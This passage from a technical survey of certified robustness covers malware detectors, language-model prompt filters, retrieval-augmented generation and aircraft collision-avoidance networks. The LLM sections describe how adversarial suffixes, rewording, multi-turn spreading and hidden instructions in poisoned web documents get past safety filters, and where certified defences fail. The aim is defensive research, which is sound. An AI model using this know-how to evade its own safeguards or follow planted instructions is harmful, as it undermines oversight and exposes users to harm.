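
Smoothing might still make large attacks harder, even without a guarantee, but the evidence is mixed. It lowered the success rate of attacks that moved code but raised it for attacks that exploited unused space. On the VirusTotal files, however, smoothing lowered the success rate of the unused-space attacks from 96.0% to 43.9%.

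The 54.1% in the last row is also too favourable. Huang and colleagues used this attack to prepare files against the undefended detector, then tested them on the smoothed one, and 99.6% succeeded. All these tests used a deletion rate of 97%, which gives a median certified radius of only 22 bytes, so they do not measure the 128-byte setting.

These edit distances come from attacks that researchers designed, so they do not show how much of a program criminals typically change. Criminals may change more, because they often disguise a program by compressing or encrypting all of it, which alters most of its bytes.

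Security companies use a tool called YARA to search files for known patterns. Huang and colleagues report that in a sample of programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches with YARA rules. An attacker could therefore defeat most of those matches by changing only those bytes. A certified neural detector running alongside YARA could guarantee that such a small change would not alter its own answer. The same guarantee could help when a criminal reuses a known program and changes only a date or a server address.

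### Larger budgets for malicious files

A malware detector mainly needs protection against malicious programs made to look harmless, because few attackers want the reverse. Huang and colleagues therefore let the smoothed detector flag a file when as few as 5% of the votes call it malicious. To avoid extra false alarms, they made the underlying network less likely to call a file malicious in any one vote.

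The median certified radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes, while the radius for harmless files fell to 10. Accuracy barely fell: the detector still missed about 7% of malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. But 578 bytes is still about a thirtieth of the number of bytes the code-moving attack changes.

Counting each machine instruction as a single edit also helps, because one instruction can contain several bytes. The median radius is again 137, now measured mostly in instructions. Huang and colleagues still describe certification against attacks that change thousands or millions of bytes as an open problem. They tested a research network on stored files and report no trial in a commercial scanner.

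*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes a detector whose guarantee does not depend on a limit on the number of edits. The detector uses features that an attacker cannot freely change, and its score never falls as those features increase. For example, if attackers can add features to a program but not remove them, no amount of added material can make a malicious program look harmless.

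The guarantee depends on knowing what attackers cannot change. The framework built on this idea learns attackers' abilities from past attacks, so an attacker with a new technique may still succeed.

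## Certificates for filters on language-model prompts

A filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model, like a malware detector, needs to resist attacks in only one direction, because attackers want harmful prompts to look harmless. Some attacks use a program to search for tokens (words or pieces of words) that get a request past the safeguards when added to the end of it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a certified defence against these attacks, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

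### Checking every shortened version

Erase-and-check works with any filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. The deployer chooses d, the maximum number of tokens to remove. The software runs the filter on the whole prompt and on every version with one to d tokens removed from the end. If the filter labels any version harmful, the software blocks the prompt.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker submits P followed by up to d extra tokens. One of the shortened versions is P itself, so the filter flags it and the software blocks the attacker's prompt.

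The guarantee holds however the attacker found the extra tokens, but it covers only prompts that the filter already catches when nothing is appended. Developers can therefore measure the certified detection rate without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to judge each text, caught 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 of its test requests. With so few requests, a filter that misses 2% of them on average would still have about a 9% chance of a perfect score.

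Within these limits, the certificate is worth having. An attack that added 20 tokens made the DistilBERT filter alone miss every request, whereas erase-and-check with d = 20 is certain to catch all 120. The certificate covers all 20 tokens of this known attack, while image certificates rarely cover the changes real attackers make.

The budget can be this large because the task is one-sided. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the software blocked a prompt only when most of the versions looked harmful, the guarantee could cover at most d/2 added tokens.

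A filter whose answers vary randomly, as Llama 2's do here, gives a weaker guarantee. The probability that it catches each attempt is at least the probability that it would catch the plain request, but an attacker can try again. If the probability for the plain request were 92%, an attacker who made ten attempts could have up to a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

### False alarms on harmless prompts

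A filter that flags everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so false alarms matter too. With d = 20 the filter makes 21 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%, of harmless prompts. With d = 30 it would block 27%.

The measured rates are far lower. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version blocked about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%. Neither rate rose much at d = 30.

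The checks are far from independent, because neighbouring versions differ by a single token and the filter usually classifies them the same way. The test prompts were short, averaging about 14 tokens, so removing 20 tokens often left nothing to classify. To prepare both filters for fragments, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete, and trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe.

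Real users would probably see more false alarms. ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, and the published examples are bland questions about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. A photographer might ask, "How can I shoot my neighbour's wedding in low light?" With the end of that question removed, a filter could reasonably flag it. The DistilBERT figure also comes from only 120 prompts, about two of which were blocked, so the true rate for similar prompts could be nearly 6%. Even at 2% to 3%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would refuse 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

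### Tokens added in other places

An attacker who knows d can append more than d tokens. The deployer could instead check every shortened version of the prompt down to the first token, which would cover additions of any length at the end. Setting d = 30 already comes close to this for the short test prompts, but a pasted document of 10,000 tokens would require 10,000 checks.

The attacker could also put the extra text at the beginning or in the middle. To cover one inserted block, the software has to check the prompt with each possible block of up to d tokens removed, which takes roughly d checks per token. With DistilBERT this took 0.3 seconds per prompt at d = 20, and the system still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts.

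Scattered tokens are much harder to cover, because the software has to try every combination of tokens to remove. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens removed, and a 100-token prompt has almost 1.3 billion. Kumar and colleagues' software took 28 seconds per prompt to cover up to six scattered tokens, even though their prompts were short.

A faster variant checks only a random sample of the shortened versions. It has no certificate, but it caught more than 90% of attacked prompts when it checked 30% of the versions. If only the exact original request could trigger the filter, a 30% sample would catch about 30% of them. Removing part of the added text is therefore enough to make many of these attacks fail.

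### What a token budget means when attackers can rephrase

All these guarantees assume that the attacker's prompt contains the harmful request word for word. Erase-and-check covers only additions, whereas the edit-distance certificates for program files also cover deletions and replacements. If an attacker rewords the request, the guarantee covers the new version only if the filter detects the new wording by itself.

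Limiting the size of a change to an image makes some sense, because a small change leaves the picture looking the same to a person. A limit counted in tokens has no such link to meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve what it says. Kumar and colleagues point out that the attacker also doesn't need to hide anything, because the person who writes the prompt is the one who wants the harmful answer.

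A deployer with a 20-token certificate can truthfully promise that any request the filter blocks will stay blocked if someone adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The certificate covers only this technique, so it doesn't show much about how hard the filter is to get past. The filter's accuracy on reworded requests can only be measured by testing it on varied wordings.

The budget better reflects what an attacker can do when the attacker controls only part of the text. If an application inserts a customer's name in the middle of a fixed prompt and limits the name to ten tokens, an attacker cannot add more than ten.

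### Boxes around sentence embeddings

Another approach tries to cover rewordings directly. Many classifiers first turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is supposed to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A verifier can then prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every embedding in a box around the original, as it can for images.

VNN-COMP 2025, the verification-tool competition that included the camera-movement benchmark, also had a benchmark for tasks of this kind, called safeNLP. Kaulen and colleagues list at least four tools that entered it. The benchmark uses two collections of sentences, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical questions that a chatbot might need to handle with care.

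A box in embedding space may contain no sentence other than the one at its centre. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tested this on the same two collections. They generated variations of each sentence, mostly by introducing typing errors and by repeating, deleting or reordering words, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. The table compares two sizes of box with boxes drawn around a sentence and a set of its variations. All figures are percentages, and the verifier ERAN produced all the proofs.

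| Box | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variations inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: variations inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value may change by 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Each value may change by 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Drawn around variations | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The smallest boxes give the best verification results but are almost useless. For the medical questions, they contain only 10 of 11,209 variations. A developer who reported only that the verifier proved 97.86% of the boxes would badly mislead readers about how many reworded questions the proofs cover.

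With better training and stronger verifiers, Casadio and colleagues considerably raised the share of boxes around variations that could be proved, to 45% for the robot questions and 88% for the medical ones. But the table's "variations inside" columns count every box, including those that no verifier could prove, so the share of variations with a guarantee is smaller than the share listed there. People also rephrase questions more freely than a program that swaps letters or repeats words, so their sentences may fall outside the boxes more often.

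A box can also contain sentences that it should not. Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and wants to know whether the other party is one. One rephrasing was only a question about whether the reader enjoys conversation. If its embedding lies inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as a question about whether the other party is human.

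VNN-COMP measures neither problem. It awards points for each correct proof or counterexample, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. safeNLP is therefore a good test of verifiers, but a high score on it is weak evidence about how a filter handles real questions.

### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The method makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge labels each answer as harmful or not. The method then returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority.

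Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that this defence works. They assume the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the attacker's added text change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the attacker wrote the last 100, and the software changes 24 characters at random in each copy. If k = 6, about 98% of the copies contain enough changes to stop the attack. With ten copies, the chance that a majority still give a harmful answer is less than one in a million.

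That number follows from what Robey and colleagues call a simplifying assumption about the attack. Unlike the ordinary smoothing theorem, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for attacks that break in the assumed way. The software cannot check this for a live prompt because it cannot identify which characters the attacker added. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee with the same assumption.

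Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that attacks always fail once enough characters are changed, and found that it rarely holds for two language models with 7 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters were changed, but their success rate never fell to zero. For one model, the fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. The assumption therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative.

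They replace it with an assumption that attacks fail with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimate ε from experiments. In the example above, with ε = 5%, each copy has about a 93% chance of stopping the attack. By their formula, two copies are then enough to stop 99.5% of attacks.

The formula needs ε to hold for each attack separately, but the experiments measure an average over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives in 5% of the copies, and voting then works very well. It could also mean that one attack in 20 survives in nearly every copy. Extra copies would not help against that attack, and attackers would keep the attacks that survive.

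SmoothLLM worked well in tests against the attacks it was designed for. With more than six copies of the prompt, it reduced the success rate of an automated suffix attack from 98% to below 1% on one model and from 51% to below 1% on another. An attack written in ordinary language was harder to stop, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate on two of the models tested. This is expected, since changing a few letters rarely destroys the meaning of a normal sentence.

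The defence also requires running the model once per copy and can make answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss on another test by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote detected no attack.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved the trade-off between robustness and useful answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the fixed instructions in a prompt intact, randomly removes parts of the rest, and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for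 methods that change characters.

Cheng and colleagues call this semantic smoothing, but the certificate counts changed positions in the text, not changes in meaning. Such a count can be restrictive, as a simple version of random removal shows. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten of them at random. If an attacker changes six tokens, about 52% of the copies contain none of the changes, so if the vote on the original prompt was unanimous, the majority result stays the same. With seven changes the share falls to 47% and the guarantee is lost. A paraphrase would change far more than seven tokens. Keeping fewer tokens in each copy would raise the limit, but the model would have less text to work with.

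The paper also describes its certificate as deterministic, but if a deployed system estimates the vote from a random sample of copies, the certificate needs a confidence level, like any other smoothing result.

Two other papers extend the range of systems covered. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer could put it in front of a closed commercial model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses conversations with several turns, which matter because an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite experiments in which manipulation across turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

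Evidence from live services is harder to find. Kumar, Robey and their colleagues report laboratory experiments, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study concerns an imaginary organisation that wants to stop 95% of attacks.

### A few corrupted documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents or the web and give the results to the language model along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who publishes a web page can get false claims or hidden instructions into the model's input without writing a prompt.

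*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence against an attacker who controls a limited number of documents but can put any text in them, so paraphrasing gives the attacker no advantage. The idea is similar to PatchCleanser's.

RobustRAG normally gives the model one document at a time and combines the separate answers. For a multiple-choice question, it counts each answer as a vote and picks the choice with the most votes. Suppose the search returns ten documents and an attacker inserts one, which pushes the lowest-ranked document off the list and leaves nine legitimate ones. If seven of those lead to answer A and two to answer B, the attacker can raise B to three votes at most, and A still wins. With one malicious document, the guarantee holds whenever the legitimate documents give the winner a lead of at least two votes.

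Free-text answers need another method, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. With ten usable answers, it keeps the keywords that occur in at least two and asks the model to answer the question from those alone. A false name that appears only in the malicious document has a count of one, so RobustRAG discards it. The attacker can still raise the count of a keyword that occurs in just one honest answer to two. To certify a question, the developer generates a final answer for every combination of these borderline keywords and checks that all the answers are correct. With more than about 15 such keywords, there are too many combinations to check, and the certification fails.

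Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one document in ten was malicious. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so it could be off by nine or ten points. Ordinary accuracy changed little in most tests, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. In actual attacks with hidden instructions, attackers got the wrong answer they wanted in at most 15% of cases, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without the defence.

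The guarantee disappears when the attacker controls five of the ten documents. An attacker would struggle to fill half of the top search results for a popular question, but a handful of new web pages might be enough for an obscure product or a little-known person. The method suits questions that several documents answer independently, and it may reject a correct fact that only one of them contains. Later work has also kept to small numbers of malicious documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, tests its own provable method with one poisoned text among eight by default.

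Certifying a question requires clean documents and the correct answer, so developers can do it only before release. In a live multiple-choice system, the winning answer's lead in the vote could provide some assurance. One malicious document adds one vote and removes one honest vote, which changes the lead by at most two. If the lead is three or more, the system would therefore have given the same answer without that document.

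RobustRAG protects the final answer, but the model still reads the malicious document during one of the separate runs. If the model can send messages or run programs during that run, instructions hidden in the document could do harm before the system combines the answers. A deployer should therefore switch off such tools until then.

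## Aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs

Some neural networks that advise aircraft when to turn have only five inputs, so a verifier can check them over whole classes of encounters, such as every case in which another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. A certificate for a picture or a prompt covers only a few of the ways the input can change, because such inputs have many more parts.

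These networks are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, the intruder. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a replacement made of 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB together. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and five inputs:

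- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own, the speed of the ownship
- v_int, the speed of the intruder.

The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values. The chosen network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

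### A property that covers a range of encounters

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that the networks ought to have. One is that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property applies to every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

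For all of these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The box covers intruders up to 3.4 degrees to either side of the ownship's nose. It also covers headings up to 2.4 degrees from π, which is directly opposite to the ownship's heading. It covers these on one side only, because angles run from −π to π and the mirror-image headings lie between −π and −3.10.

Unlike a robustness certificate, the head-on property has no central input, and it rules out a particular wrong answer everywhere in the box.

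Engineers can write such a property because each input is a physical quantity. A pilot can read the five ranges, picture the encounters and judge whether the requirement makes sense. Almost every point in the box defined by those ranges is also a possible encounter, whereas most points in a box around an image or a sentence embedding are inputs that no camera or writer would produce.

Having few inputs also makes it practical to divide a hard problem into easier ones, which is infeasible for an ImageNet image. Halving the range of every input to one of these networks produces only 32 smaller boxes.

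### Ten properties and 244 hours

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, searches for an input that breaks a property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. Once it has fixed each ReLU as on or off, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can solve the problem.

Each of the 300 units has two cases, so trying every combination would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ problems. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting the values of some units be temporarily inconsistent and correcting them one at a time. It splits a unit into its cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

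The table gives the results. Times exclude the checks that did not finish.

| Property | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | In the same encounters, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, fails on 35 | 23.0 |
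| 3 | No "clear of conflict" for an intruder ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 |
| 4 | No "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder ahead and flying the same way | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5 | "Strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6 | "Clear of conflict" for an intruder sufficiently far away | Proved for 1 network | 50.1 |
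| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation is large | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | Fails on 1 network | 11.1 |
| 9 | "Strong left" for a near intruder, even after "weak right" | Proved for 1 network | 27.7 |
| 10 | "Clear of conflict" for a distant intruder | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 |

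Property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks that the system uses after advising a turn. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The problem was therefore in the requirement rather than the networks. A deployer who drops a requirement after a failed check should record the reason, because otherwise almost any failure could be explained away.

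The failure of property 8 is a real fault in the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Reluplex found an input for which this network's output differs from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

Property 7 concerns the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and the same 100 seconds. The property's input box covers every distance, direction and speed in the operating range, which helps explain why Reluplex could not finish.

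The finished checks took 244 hours in total, an average of almost 90 minutes each. VNN-COMP 2025, the verification-tool competition, still uses these networks, which have only about 13,000 parameters each. Kaulen and colleagues state that the time limits for all tasks in one benchmark can total at most six hours. Divided equally among the 171 checks in the table, that would allow about two minutes per check. A time limit doesn't show how many checks the tools complete. The rules also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer because fast verifiers can make mistakes.

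### Robustness around single encounters

Katz and colleagues also tested one network's ordinary robustness around each of five arbitrary inputs, at five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1.

For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same at radius 0.1. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05, and for one of them Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds. The smaller radii don't necessarily indicate a fault, because a system with five advisories has to switch between them somewhere, and an encounter close to a switch will have a small robust radius however good the network is.

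Proof time rose steeply with the radius. For the slowest input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. Proofs for the five inputs would not help much in flight, since the next encounter will almost certainly not match any of them.

A single radius is also hard to interpret when the inputs have different units. Without scaling, a radius of 0.1 would be about an inch of distance but almost six degrees of direction. If each input is scaled by its full range, the same radius is about 6,000 feet, 36 degrees and more than 100 feet per second. The region-wide properties avoid this problem by giving a separate range for each input, which an engineer can compare with sensor accuracy.

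### A network with the lookup table as backup

Even if all ten properties held, they would cover only some encounters. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use proofs in a different way. Their design treats the lookup table as the definition of correct behaviour, and uses the network only where a verifier has proved its advisories acceptable:

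1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes whose edges follow the grid of the lookup table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives only those advisories anywhere in the box.
3. If the proof fails, they store the box with its part of the table. The stored part is called the safety net.
4. In flight, the software finds the box that contains the current encounter. If the box is in the safety net, the software uses the table, and otherwise it runs the network.

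If the table gives "weak left" at every corner of a box, the network must output "weak left" throughout the box. If some corners give "weak left" and others "strong left", either output is acceptable anywhere inside. About 87% of the boxes have only one acceptable output.

Damour and colleagues tested the design for aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. This left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast, incomplete verifier, processed all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Complete verifiers, including Reluplex, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly could not resolve.

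*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best networks from that work agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time and needed safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB. Each stored box takes 24 bytes, so the safety nets hold about 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes. Each network could therefore handle about 98% of the boxes or more without the table.

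The published memory figures are inconsistent, however. Damour and colleagues' text puts both safety nets at about 4 kB and the 45 original networks at 150 MB, but Katz and colleagues put the original networks at less than 3 MB. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 paper, gave 3 MB in a talk. The smaller figure fits the networks' design, because 45 sets of 13,000 parameters at four bytes each take about 2.4 MB. Any of these sizes would fit in the 512 MB of memory on Christensen and colleagues' reference flight computer, but the full table would not, because it needs about 4 GB.

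This design is a good model for using certificates that cover only part of the input space. When the verifier fails to prove a box, the system needs slightly more memory but still follows the table. The boxes also cover every encounter in the chosen range, including ones nobody has tested. The verifier runs before the flight, so the software only has to look up a box while flying, which is quick.

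The design needs a trusted fallback that can answer every query immediately. ACAS Xu has one because its networks were trained to copy an existing table. An image classifier or a prompt filter has no such table, and its fallback is usually a person or a refusal.

The fixed speeds are the main gap in the evidence. Damour and colleagues argue that they usually represent the worst case, because the table gives similar advisories to slower aircraft, but this does not prove the result for other speeds. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slow part of the verification would take eight to ten months on one computer, though boxes with five varying inputs are harder to verify than boxes with three.

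### Checking every point on a grid

Christensen and colleagues built newer safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid instead of using a verifier, and stored each point where the answer was wrong. On average, the HCAS networks were right at 99.65% of the points and the VCAS networks at 97.77%.

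This check doesn't cover a network's outputs between the grid points, so the software rounds each live input to the nearest point. The combined system then always gives the table's advisory for that point. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so their advisories can still differ from the combined system's.

The memory savings are less convincing. The safety net and networks together take 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare both with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, but the simplified systems have far fewer grid points. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each point would give exactly the same answers in less memory, about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS safety net and networks to about 20 MiB, so the method may still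 save memory on larger tables.

### Near collisions in the complete system

The proofs so far each cover a single advisory. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories and on how the ownship moves between them. An analysis that includes this movement is called closed-loop, and one that covers only a network's inputs and outputs is called open-loop.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 networks in closed loop. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once.

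The method works backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each group of such states, the software calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checks whether the networks would have given the advisory that led there. It repeats this step until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. A chain that reaches this distance is a complete encounter in which the system fails to prevent a near mid-air collision.

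To keep the number of checks finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. They then replayed each failure without rounding to see whether it also occurred in the original system.

The software usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this problem.

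In another, more worrying failure, the intruder is behind the ownship, which is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then advises a turn that takes the ownship back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the advice.

Random simulation would rarely find such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at a constant altitude difference of zero, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one simulation in 21 million did. Simulation found failures only when the ownship was fairly slow, at no more than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

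Bak and Tran could prove safety for a narrower range of speeds. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the software took 32 minutes to rule out every near collision. This proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, so a deployer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a near collision could in principle occur between two checks.

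### How the proofs can hold while the system fails

The head-on property shows that a proof about one advisory can be weak evidence of safety. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. Reluplex has proved that the network will advise a turn in this situation, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn comes too late to avoid a near collision.

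The system may not make a decision inside the box. The box is 300 feet deep and the aircraft cross it in about 0.15 seconds, while advisories come once a second, so at least five out of six such encounters would pass through it between advisories. The property also allows a turn in either direction, so a turn into the intruder's path would satisfy it. The box makes up about one forty-millionth of a network's operating range by volume.

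Aircraft can collide even when each advisory is certified as robust. Suppose one network advises "weak left", and the network used after a "weak left" advises "weak right". Each advisory may be stable under small changes to the inputs, but an aircraft that keeps alternating between them flies almost straight ahead.

How the inputs are encoded can also cause problems. In a 159-second failure found by Bak and Tran, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the direction to the intruder changes from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. A certificate for an input near π would not reveal the problem unless the perturbation set also included the equivalent directions near −π.

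The hybrid design does not solve this problem either, because it guarantees only that the system follows the table. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, so their results do not show whether the table would have made the same mistakes. A deployer would need a closed-loop analysis of the table as well.

Such an analysis is easier when fewer quantities vary. With the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier study of the simpler HCAS networks at the same speeds took 227 hours of processor time, although its method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

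Researchers now compare closed-loop tools every year. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that tested four tools on 12 control problems. One problem involves a vertical collision avoidance system with nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 hidden units. They still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

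### Prototypes and systems in service

Large commercial aircraft carry an older system, TCAS II, which does not use neural networks. ACAS X is its intended successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The official ACAS Xu design uses lookup tables, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the 45 networks as an alternative. Engineers have flight-tested a table-based version for small drones and planned to flight-test a neural network version.

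The networks that Katz and colleagues verified, and that Bak and Tran found unsafe, copy an early prototype of the tables, so their failures are not evidence of a fault in any aircraft now flying. The proofs also do not apply to a finished product, because retraining a network or changing the table would require new proofs.

HCAS and VCAS are even further from being products. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each combination of previous advisory and time, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They warn that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs.

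## A bearing-wear estimator and the rules for formal evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace have tried out formal proofs on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. This network's mistakes matter less than those of a collision avoidance system. EASA and Collins published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that hardware or software behaves as required, and neural network verifiers are one example.

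EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. A wrong estimate therefore doesn't affect a flight directly, although it could leave a worn bearing in service.

Aircraft software developers have a particular reason to want such proofs. They normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure reveals little about a neural network, because a single test can exercise all of it.

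### Stability and monotonicity

The estimator takes a time window of condition indicators, which are measures of wear calculated from sensor signals. It returns one number, the bearing's remaining useful life.

A classifier's certificate guarantees that the class stays the same, but a numerical estimate will nearly always move a little when the readings do. A certificate for the estimator therefore needs a tolerance ε on the output as well as a limit δ on the input:

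for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the network estimates 210 hours for a bearing, and a verifier proves that changing the readings by up to 5% would move the estimate by at most 20 hours. If the airline replaces bearings at 200 hours, this proof is not enough to decide whether to replace this one, because the estimate could be anywhere from 190 to 230. The same proof would be enough for a bearing with an estimate of 260 hours, because the estimate would stay above 200. In general, the proven limit on how far the estimate can move should be compared with the distance from the estimate to the nearest maintenance threshold.

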